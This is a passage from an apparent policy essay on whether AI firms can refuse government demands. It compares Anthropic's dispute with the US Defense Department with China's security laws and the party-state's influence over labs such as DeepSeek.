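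One version of this argument doesn't require the government to punish anyone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a vital system while reserving control over lawful uses of it. Michael said that Anthropic's negotiators had offered exceptions only if the department called the company in real time to ask for them. If so, this would be a serious problem in a war. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, and Amodei had said in public that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

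The government's worry about hidden changes to Claude also resembles Forethought's concern about hidden loyalties. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. This is a good reason for the military to test its models and buy from several suppliers, but a weaker one for singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. A company planning sabotage would also have been wiser to accept the contract and keep quiet.

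The democratic argument is strongest when the law is clear and someone other than the president can enforce it. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's restrictions would have barely constrained the military, but they would also have added little to the law. They would matter most where the law doesn't address a use, or where the executive branch interprets the law in its own favor and keeps the results secret. In those cases, "all lawful uses" could mean whatever the executive branch's own lawyers approve. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, which would address the complaint about unelected company executives and bind every supplier equally.

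### How much a refusal can prevent

Anthropic refused the US government and survived. Nobody arrested Amodei or took the company's shares, and Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept criticising the government and won in one of two courts. Khodorkovsky, by contrast, was imprisoned and lost his company.

Exclusion was still a heavy penalty. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The actual loss should be smaller, because the estimate included the wider bans that Lin struck down. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller firm that depended on defence contracts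 might have had to give in before any court ruled.

Anthropic's restrictions also gave it less control than the dispute over them suggests. Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts to Claude. The monitoring tool in Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't access them and the tool couldn't block anything. If the department had signed the contract and then used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might have learned of it only from a leak. In the model's terms, a firm that hands over a finished system under these conditions gives up most of its control, even if it keeps ownership and gets the contract terms it wants.

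A firm could make its limits harder to evade by training the model to refuse, which would work without the government's cooperation. The department could find such refusals in testing and reject the model, so this too would mostly deny the government a product rather than limit how the government uses it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such training can also count as manipulation and justify excluding the firm.

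The refusal also didn't deny the state the capability. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A refusal is less effective when the government has more labs to ask. To use invented numbers, suppose each of three labs has an 80% chance of rejecting a demand and decides independently. The chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the government finds a willing supplier almost half the time. With ten labs, it finds one 89% of the time.

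Companies influence each other's decisions about whether to refuse. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and other firms may be less likely to refuse after seeing the result. But Microsoft supported Anthropic in court, as did OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, whose brief is listed on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If staff across the industry refused the same work, a government would have much more trouble finding a substitute, at least while it still needed their labour.

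The military could replace the AI in this dispute. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it could wait that long. In April, after Anthropic announced a stronger model called Mythos, White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A unique capability evidently gives a firm some bargaining power. But if a single lab had AGI and no rival could offer anything close, the government could no longer respond to a refusal by changing supplier. It would have far more reason to use the Defense Production Act, or to ask Congress for the power that Truman lacked. So k could be low for today's AI models but high for AGI, under the same constitution and courts.

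## Can a Chinese AI firm lawfully refuse its government?

A Chinese AI firm has some formal legal grounds for refusing a government demand, but almost nowhere to argue them. The four security laws that matter most are the Counter-Espionage Law, the Cybersecurity Law, the National Intelligence Law and the Data Security Law. China's legislature passed them between 2014 and 2021 and has amended all but the Data Security Law.

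### What the four laws require

The best-known relevant law is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help. These agencies include the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military, so several of them could approach the same lab.

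Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files and other items. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, apparently including data centres, and install their own equipment there. They must return everything afterwards and pay for it.

The law also limits what agencies can do. They must respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organisations (Article 8), and their officials must not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets (Article 19). Anyone can report an abuse to "the relevant authorities", who must investigate and reply, and nobody may retaliate (Article 27). But the law doesn't provide for a judge to hear a firm's objection before the firm has to comply.

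Under China's National Intelligence Law, anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces workplace discipline, a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution (Article 28). Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries similar penalties. The law doesn't define obstruction, so it is unclear whether a firm that merely declines a request is guilty of it.

The Counter-Espionage Law is narrower, because its duties apply when state security is investigating espionage. Article 41 of the 2023 revision, in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), requires telecoms, internet and delivery companies to give investigators "necessary support and assistance". Other articles let officers collect documents and data once the head of a city-level state security office approves. The American counter-intelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned companies that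 the revision also widened the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data or materials related to national security. A frontier model's parameters are an obvious target for foreign spies, so investigators would usually have a plausible reason to visit a lab.

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which is broad enough to include a model's parameters. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law doesn't require a judge to be involved. Article 36 forbids firms from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official permission. A separate article lets the state review data processing that might affect national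 security, and the result is final.

The Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators, which include anyone who provides a service over a network, such as a chatbot. Article 30 requires them to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The latest amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, explicitly put cybersecurity work under the Communist Party's leadership and promise state support for AI research. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) does not list the duty to assist among the changes.

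A firm that refuses this technical support, and won't correct itself, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, with up to 100,000 yuan more for the managers responsible, according to a Japanese translation of the amended law by JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency. The maximum for the firm is about $74,000, less than a third of what the American government threatened to fine Yahoo for each day it refused to hand over data. A large AI company could easily pay that, so if Chinese firms almost always comply, fear of this fine is unlikely to be the reason.

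### What a lab might have to hand over

User data is the simplest case. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to collect the real identities of people who use services such as messaging. A lab that runs a chatbot therefore holds records that the police can request under any of several laws.

Model parameters are harder to fit into the statutes because the drafters mostly had documents and communications in mind. But model parameters are stored as files, and the powers to take files and data contain no exception for valuable ones. The firm could object that the agency didn't need the whole model to investigate a particular crime, and the Counter-Espionage Law supports that objection by limiting data collection to what the task requires.

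The government might also want engineers to remove a model's safeguards or retrain it for surveillance. The "technical support" required by the Cybersecurity Law could cover this, and nothing in the law excludes it. The written law is as unsettled in China as in the United States on whether a company must write code it objects to, but a Chinese firm would have much more trouble getting a court to consider the question.

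The four laws mainly give the state access. None lets the government take ownership of a lab or set its research agenda, but access may be enough for the state to get its own AGI. If state security copies an AGI's parameters and has the chips to run them, the state and the company each have one. In the simple model used earlier, either the firm or the state decides. After copying, each decides how to use its own copy, so the company's independence does not restrain the state.

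### How broad is the intelligence law?

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 7 obliges companies to spy. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw a move from defence to offence, because earlier security laws mostly required citizens to help catch foreign spies, whereas this one could also require them to help China gather intelligence. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further and describes the law as an announcement that Beijing would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world.

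Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who translates Chinese statutes, reads China's National Intelligence Law more narrowly. Article 7 is in the chapter of general principles and requires help only "in accordance with the law", so a particular demand arguably needs a legal basis elsewhere. Article 11 directs intelligence agencies to collect information about foreigners, and people working with them, who endanger China's security. An order to steal a foreign lab's model for commercial gain would fit that description poorly. Gu Bin, a law scholar in Beijing, likewise argued in a newspaper article that Westerners had misunderstood Article 7. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) disputes his article.

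Other parts of the law favour the broad reading. Under Article 2, the purposes of intelligence work include informing major national decisions and protecting economic and social development. Officials could describe almost any demand for advanced AI in those terms. Several articles also refer to "relevant state regulations" without identifying them, so a firm may not be able to find out exactly what an agency is allowed to do.

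The narrow reading seems to describe better what the law's words require, but it is much less useful for predicting what a company could refuse. Daum, who titled his 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, doesn't claim otherwise.

### Huawei's lawyers and Donald Clarke's reply

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, faced this question when the United States and its allies considered banning its products. It commissioned a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, and submitted it to the American telecoms regulator, the Financial Times reported. Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law didn't empower the government to make Huawei put back doors or spyware in its equipment. Huawei also said it would never hand over customers' data, even if the government asked.

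Outside China, many experts didn't believe this. Tom's Hardware's *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts* describes a CNBC report in which Jerome Cohen of New York University and others said Huawei would have no choice but to comply. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned Zhong Lun's independence because the law firm's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei had also cited a review by Clifford Chance, a London law firm, as an independent legal opinion, though the review stated that it was not an opinion on Chinese law. The managing partner's Party post doesn't prove that Zhong Lun's reasoning was wrong, but it makes it hard to imagine the firm publishing the opposite conclusion.

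Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, examined the reasoning in *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019) and found it unconvincing. His main objection was that the wording of the statutes matters less than who enforces them. A law that doesn't authorise an order protects Huawei only if a court will stop the government from giving the order anyway, and he saw no Chinese court willing to do that. But Jacques deLisle, another American scholar of Chinese law, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

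Clarke's argument is stronger. In January 2017, five months before the intelligence law passed, the president of China's Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Chinese companies and citizens do sue local governments over matters such as land and licences, and sometimes win. National security cases are different. A firm can appeal against a penalty under the Counter-Espionage Law and then go to court, but the judges answer to the same Party as the security services.

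Huawei's law firm, Zhong Lun, explains in *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* that state security organs can also impose administrative penalties and investigate crimes. A manager who refuses an official's request may therefore be refusing someone who can open a criminal case against him.

American suspicion also predates the disputed Article 7. In 2012, five years before the article existed, a congressional committee investigated Huawei and its rival ZTE. It did not establish that either had breached national security, but it concluded that Chinese law would oblige both to cooperate with government requests. Clarke's objection would still stand if the legislature repealed Article 7.

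In 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged that organisations must assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local laws overseas. That assurance does not protect a lab whose engineers and computers are in Hangzhou. It is also unclear whether the statutes stop at the border. Carlsson (2025) points out in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish briefing on the intelligence law, that several related laws define national security broadly and can apply to conduct outside China.

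### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Demands from intelligence agencies are secret, but China has publicly enforced a related duty against a private technology company. The duty concerns software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system. Anyone who learns of one before the software's makers fix it can use it for spying.

The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to report flaws in their products, and a rule that took effect in September 2021 gives them two days after learning of a flaw to inform the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rule also bars anyone from publishing details before a fix is available, unless the authorities agree, and from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. It encourages people who find flaws in someone else's product to tell the ministry, but doesn't require them to.

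On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is free software that a vast number of programs use to record events on a computer. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The ministry learned of the flaw from someone else on 9 December, about two weeks after Apache did. Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its vulnerability-sharing platform. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance.

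It is unclear whether the company broke the rule. Alibaba Cloud was allowed to tell Apache about the flaw because Apache made Log4j, and the two-day deadline applies to a company's own products. The ministry could argue that Alibaba Cloud's products contained Log4j. But Alibaba Cloud didn't publicly contest the point, and other companies had good reason to conclude that the ministry expected them to report serious flaws whether or not the text required it. This is consistent with Clarke's view of how Chinese law works.

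But the penalty was mild, and the ministry is a regulator, not an intelligence service. The connection to spying is less certain. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry's platform shares reports with bodies that include an office of the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft had said a year earlier that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more unpublished flaws. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular attack used a flaw a company had reported.

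The 2026 amendments increased the possible punishment for failing to report a flaw to a fine of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, if the failure has exceptionally severe consequences. The duty could matter much more for an AI lab than it did for Alibaba Cloud. A lab whose model finds thousands of flaws in other companies' software would be a valuable source for the state, and after the Log4j case few labs would treat the encouragement to report those flaws as optional.

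### China and the United States compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General duties to help intelligence agencies, state security and police | Separate powers for particular purposes, such as surveillance of foreigners abroad or priority for defence orders |
| Prior approval by a judge | None; security officials approve some measures themselves | A judge issues search warrants and All Writs orders; a secret court approves Section 702 procedures yearly; none for Defense Production Act orders |
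| Right to challenge | Complaint to the authorities, or appeal against a penalty; no independent court | Challenge before independent judges, though sometimes in secret or after the firm has had to comply |
| Freedom to disclose the demand | Secrecy is the default; leaking can bring detention or prosecution | Secrecy is common in intelligence cases, but firms can contest gag orders and publish rough totals |
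| Known refusals | None of an intelligence demand | Yahoo (lost), Apple (government dropped the case), Anthropic (won in one court, lost in another) |

The United States and China are most alike in how they treat foreigners' chat logs. Either government can obtain them in secret, probably without the user ever knowing. The countries differ most when the government wants something the law doesn't clearly cover, such as a model without its safeguards. Anthropic could refuse in public and spend months in court while its chief executive remained free, but no Chinese AI company has tried anything similar.

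Large Chinese firms have sometimes resisted demands unrelated to intelligence work. In 2019 newspapers reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Two years later, after a regulatory crackdown, Alibaba's financial affiliate began sharing data from its main consumer-credit service with the central bank. The firms had gained a delay rather than a right to refuse, though a delay may matter if an AI system is changing quickly.

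### What is known about Chinese AI labs

There is very little direct evidence of intelligence demands on Chinese AI labs. No lab has published such a demand, and no court judgment or leaked order describes one in detail. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations, but Reuters could not verify all of his claims. Even if he was right, DeepSeek's willing support would not show what happens to a firm that refuses.

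The lack of known refusals is also weak evidence that firms always comply. Agencies may rarely ask, companies and officials may settle disagreements privately, or secrecy may hide the cases where a company objected. Estimating k would require both the number of demands and the number of refusals, and neither is public.

Beijing has some reason to limit its demands on Chinese firms. The Cipher Brief argues that the intelligence law led foreign governments and companies to suspect all Chinese citizens and firms, and each proven case of compelled spying would deepen that suspicion. This may protect a lab that sells to customers abroad from routine demands. It would be unlikely to protect a lab that had built AGI, because the system would be worth far more to the state than any lost exports.

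## How does China's party-state direct AI labs it does not own?

In China's party-state, one party's organisation runs through the government, the army and large firms. Officials can influence an AI lab without legally demanding its data or help. They can place people inside the company, invest in it, ration its chips, approve its products and buy them for the army. Most of these methods give officials more control over what a lab offers the public than over its research.

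### Why ownership is a poor guide

The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership reveals little about who controls a large Chinese company. State-owned firms often had more freedom than outsiders assumed because supervision was weak, while private firms had less because they relied on officials for licences, subsidies and loans. In 95 of the 100 largest private firms, the founder or controlling owner was a current or former member of a party-state body, such as a legislature or an official advisory conference.

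That figure is evidence of closeness, which isn't the same as obedience. A legislative seat might give officials influence over the founder, raising k, or give the founder influence over officials, raising j.

The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai call China's current system "party-state capitalism". They argue that the country's older state capitalism mainly pursued growth, but that under Xi Jinping the Party has put its own political security first and made wider use of tools that work on any firm, including Party organisations, small state shareholdings and pressure to show loyalty. This shift matters for AGI because a party that feared rivals would watch a lab more closely as its systems improved, whereas a government that mainly wanted growth would have good reason to leave a productive lab alone.

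### Party committees

A Party committee is a Communist Party organisation inside a company or other body. Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for Party organisations in companies and requires companies to give them the "necessary conditions" for their activities. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever there are three or more full Party members.

According to official figures, 73% of private firms had Party organisations at the end of 2017, while a 2018 survey by the national business federation found them in 48%. The two figures probably cover different sets of firms. Among the 500 largest private companies the share was above 90%, so a large technology company that trains AI models almost certainly has a Party organisation.

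The Party's constitution lets the Party committee in a state-owned firm discuss and decide major matters, but a private firm's committee only carries out Party policy, guides and supervises the firm in obeying the law, and leads the trade union. It has no formal power to appoint the chief executive, set the research budget or overrule the board. When Beijing told state firms to write the Party's role into their corporate charters, most did, but Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) that few private firms followed. A private firm's Party secretary may also be one of its managers, who depends on the owner for a salary.

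A Party committee may matter more as a source of information. A government can't seize an AGI it doesn't know about, and a Party member on the research staff could report a breakthrough months before the company announced it.

### Special management shares

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state holding, often about 1%, that carries a board seat or veto. Chinese officials developed the idea for media companies because they wanted a say over content without buying the business.

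In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. One of the three was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The new shareholder appointed an official, Wu Shugang, as one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times reported that the subsidiary's charter gave him a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the division of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could presumably outvote him on anything that didn't require unanimity, but they would know he represented the state.

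In January 2023, a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took a 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. The subsidiary belongs to Alibaba's digital media business, while Alibaba's cloud division develops the Qwen AI models, so the stake gives officials a formal say in the media business but not in how Alibaba trains AI. Officials might take such stakes in AI labs too, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users raises similar worries about content. However, they already have another way to control what chatbots tell the public.

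### State investment funds

State investors have become much more active in Chinese AI. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). A state fund can decide which start-ups get money and can bargain for votes, a board seat or a promise to build something in a particular city.

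It is often hard to see how much of an AI lab the state owns. The corporate data company WireScreen (2026) found that 18 government bodies hold a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. These bodies, which include the national pension fund with 7.4% and a district asset office with 0.1%, invest through other funds and partnerships, so none appears on the company's register of direct shareholders. A pension fund that owns part of a partnership probably has no say over Moonshot's models, so the 18.1% total overstates the state's control, though the share register understates its stake.

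In a field experiment published as *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked managers of Chinese private equity and venture capital funds to rate profiles of possible investors. On average, the managers preferred investors without government ties, mainly because they expected political interference. The best-performing managers disliked government investors most. A lab that can raise money elsewhere therefore has some protection from that interference.

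Officials can reduce that protection by limiting who else may invest. In April 2026, according to Lazarus, China's top economic planning agency told the AI developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American capital without government clearance.

### Chips and computing power

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and American export controls have made the best ones scarce in China. Chinese officials also restrict which chips companies can buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved DeepSeek's purchase of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, subject to conditions that officials were still working out.

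DeepSeek's experience suggests that officials can push a lab towards Chinese hardware but can't ensure that the hardware works for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, so the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

DeepSeek then gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, several weeks' early access to its V4 model, Reuters reported in Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026). An industry analyst saw this as part of a government strategy, though Reuters couldn't establish why DeepSeek did it. An American official also claimed in the report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips inside China, apparently in breach of export controls.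 If so, DeepSeek was still relying on Nvidia while helping Huawei, the chipmaker Beijing favours.

DeepSeek now plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. The more a lab depends on a domestic supplier that can't meet demand, the more officials can affect the lab's pace by deciding who gets chips first. This is probably their strongest influence on research, but it is crude, because withholding chips can slow or stop a training run but can't determine what the model learns.

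### Registration of public models

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if they offer a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules require output to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the government. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

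A technical standard from 2024 defines the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, including some on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were also testing companies' models.

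Registration gives officials a veto over what the Chinese public can use. It also affects training, because companies have to filter their data and adjust their models to pass. But the rules don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A lab could build AGI and run it internally for months without having to register it, and control of it might matter most during that time.

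### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai (2021) argue that it is closer to an aspiration than to what some American officials have implied, a policy that turned every Chinese company into an arm of the military. China adopted it because its military and private companies worked together badly, and many of the barriers between them remained.

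The best public data on contracts come from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a CSET study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou. They examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which named about 1,560 winning organisations. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties were prominent among the top winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, which the study calls nontraditional vendors. About two-thirds of those companies had been founded since 2010.

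These figures show that private companies have broad access to military AI work, but not how much of the money they receive. The three-quarters figure is a share of repeat winners, so a small software firm counts as much as a missile manufacturer. The data also exclude classified contracts, which probably include much of the most sensitive work. WireScreen's findings about Moonshot are another reason to be cautious about relying on a company's own report that it has no state owners.

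Procurement lets the military decide what to pay for, and a firm that doesn't want the work can avoid bidding. But a lab that publishes open-weight models, as DeepSeek does, can't prevent military use by declining to bid, because contractors can install its models without asking. In October 2025 Reuters found that about a dozen military tenders that year had named DeepSeek. The Chinese military may therefore be using DeepSeek's models extensively without directing the company at all.

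### Who controls DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is the best case for separating ownership from control because it had no outside investors until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* argued that the company was not a government front because, unlike a typical state-backed business, it published its methods and had no near-term plan to make a profit.

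By February 2025 all three state-owned telecoms operators had adopted DeepSeek's models, and the industry ministry had publicly welcomed this, according to Shanghai Daily's *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse*. A large state customer gives officials some influence over a lab, but the state had no known shareholding in DeepSeek at that point.

Liang strengthened his legal position before he let investors in. In April 2026 he put more of his own money into the company, which raised his direct holding from 1% to 34%. Including shares held through a partnership, he effectively owned 84.3%, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*.

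In June DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion. Early reports, including Lazarus's, named the Big Fund, the state's main investor in chipmakers, as the lead investor, but later accounts contradict them. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang put in the most. The amounts in the table below come from TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), and the last column is based on The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

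| Investor | Billion yuan | Reported voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Yes; he also manages the partnership that holds the commercial investors' money |
| Tencent | 10 | None |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | None |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each | None |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | Yes |

The Information, a technology news site, reported that the commercial investors put their money into a partnership that Liang runs and agreed not to sell for five years. It reported that the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and could sell at any time. Reuters could not immediately verify these terms. A Bloomberg headline carried by Techmeme's *Sources*, citing unnamed sources, also reports that the fund got voting rights but Tencent and JD.com did not.

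The fund's stake must be tiny. A luggage maker that had invested indirectly in DeepSeek disclosed a price that valued the company at about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. At that price, 1 billion yuan buys a little under 0.3%. This is an estimate, since neither DeepSeek nor the fund has published the stake and the fund may have paid a different price.

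Nobody has published what the fund's votes cover either. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter analysis, claims they cover the model roadmap, licensing decisions and international deals, but gives no source. Ordinary votes on 0.3% of the shares would be too few to decide anything. A private agreement could give the fund a veto or a board seat, as ByteDance's charter did for a 1% shareholder, but there is no public evidence of such an agreement.

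The state put in much more money in the next round. In October, The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* reported that DeepSeek was close to raising about 100 billion yuan, with Tencent and CATL again among the largest investors. Company records in November showed 31 new investors, including subsidiaries of the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom. State investors supplied more than a fifth of the money, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Some other state investors stayed out because they rejected the partnership structure.

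The new investment doesn't seem to have weakened Liang's control. The 31 investors belong to a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and a company 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership. A China Mobile subsidiary supplied 7.65% of the partnership's capital, equivalent to about 1.3% of DeepSeek. This indirect stake is over four times the national fund's estimated stake but apparently carries no vote.

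ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* puts Liang Wenfeng's direct and indirect holding in DeepSeek at about 67.4%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter, increase its capital or merge it, so he could do any of these alone unless a private agreement prevents it.

On paper, Liang controls DeepSeek about as firmly as any founder could. Raising money also doesn't seem to have changed his aim. According to Jiang, he told investors that DeepSeek wanted to work only on what would make its models more intelligent. But officials can stop him without winning a shareholder vote. They can block DeepSeek's chip purchases, and the company also needs registration for its public service and approval for the stock market listing it is preparing in Shanghai. In 2020, officials halted the listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

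### Who decides whether DeepSeek's models stay open?

Liang told investors in 2026 that he would keep developing open models while pursuing AGI. In December 2026 DeepSeek set conditions for withholding models from public download, so a model that meets those conditions would stay on computers the company controls.

The company's ownership doesn't show who chose these conditions. Liang had enough votes to adopt them alone, and the national fund's known holding was too small to impose them, but a regulator could have asked for them without any votes. Liang would also have had his own reasons to want them. A company preparing to sell shares may want to charge for its best model instead of giving it away, and a developer may reasonably fear that strangers will use a powerful model for cyberattacks.

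Other labs' next moves may help show whether DeepSeek's decision came from Beijing or from Liang. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all adopted similar conditions within a few weeks, a common instruction from Beijing would be the most likely explanation. If they kept publishing models as strong as the ones DeepSeek withheld, the decision would more likely have been Liang's.

The conditions could make control of DeepSeek more valuable, whoever set them. Officials gain little by seizing a company whose best model is already on the internet. But if DeepSeek keeps the model's parameters private, the army can no longer simply download them. Liang could then refuse to share them, and the state would have a stronger reason to compel him.

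### The limits of state direction

Chinese AI labs compete hard with one another, and they probably would compete less if officials directed their research in detail. When DeepSeek released a cheap new model in September 2026, shares in two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, fell, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Labs also hire away one another's staff. CIW reports that DeepSeek researchers had left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and suggests that Liang raised money largely to keep the rest. Tencent, which WireScreen found had invested in all five leading start-ups, may soften this competition somewhat.

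Officials also disagree with one another. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Three months later, seven agencies, including the planning agency and the science and industry ministries, issued the final version. It required only effective steps to improve the data, and it added the exemption for models not offered to the public. Agencies responsible for growth had apparently persuaded the CAC to relax the draft.

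Local governments also have their own interests. A city that invests in a start-up wants jobs, tax revenue and a famous company, even if another city is funding a similar one. In July 2025 Xi publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Most of the money is still private. In February 2025 Alibaba alone pledged at least 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the $8.2 billion in the national AI fund. Government plans also emphasise using AI more than inventing it. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Liang, by contrast, was already pursuing AGI before DeepSeek had any known state investor.

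There is therefore a strong case that the party-state does not fully direct the labs' ordinary research and business decisions. The case is much weaker for k, because labs that compete fiercely for customers can still all obey the same order, and local officials who protect a start-up from a ministry are unlikely to protect it from Xi.

Chinese officials don't appear to direct DeepSeek day to day, so if the state seized its AGI, people who had never run a frontier lab would be in charge of one. This suggests a higher c, the extra risk from a sudden seizure, and makes private control in China look less safe than it would if the state were already closely involved.

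## Who prevails when rulers and oligarchs contend for control?

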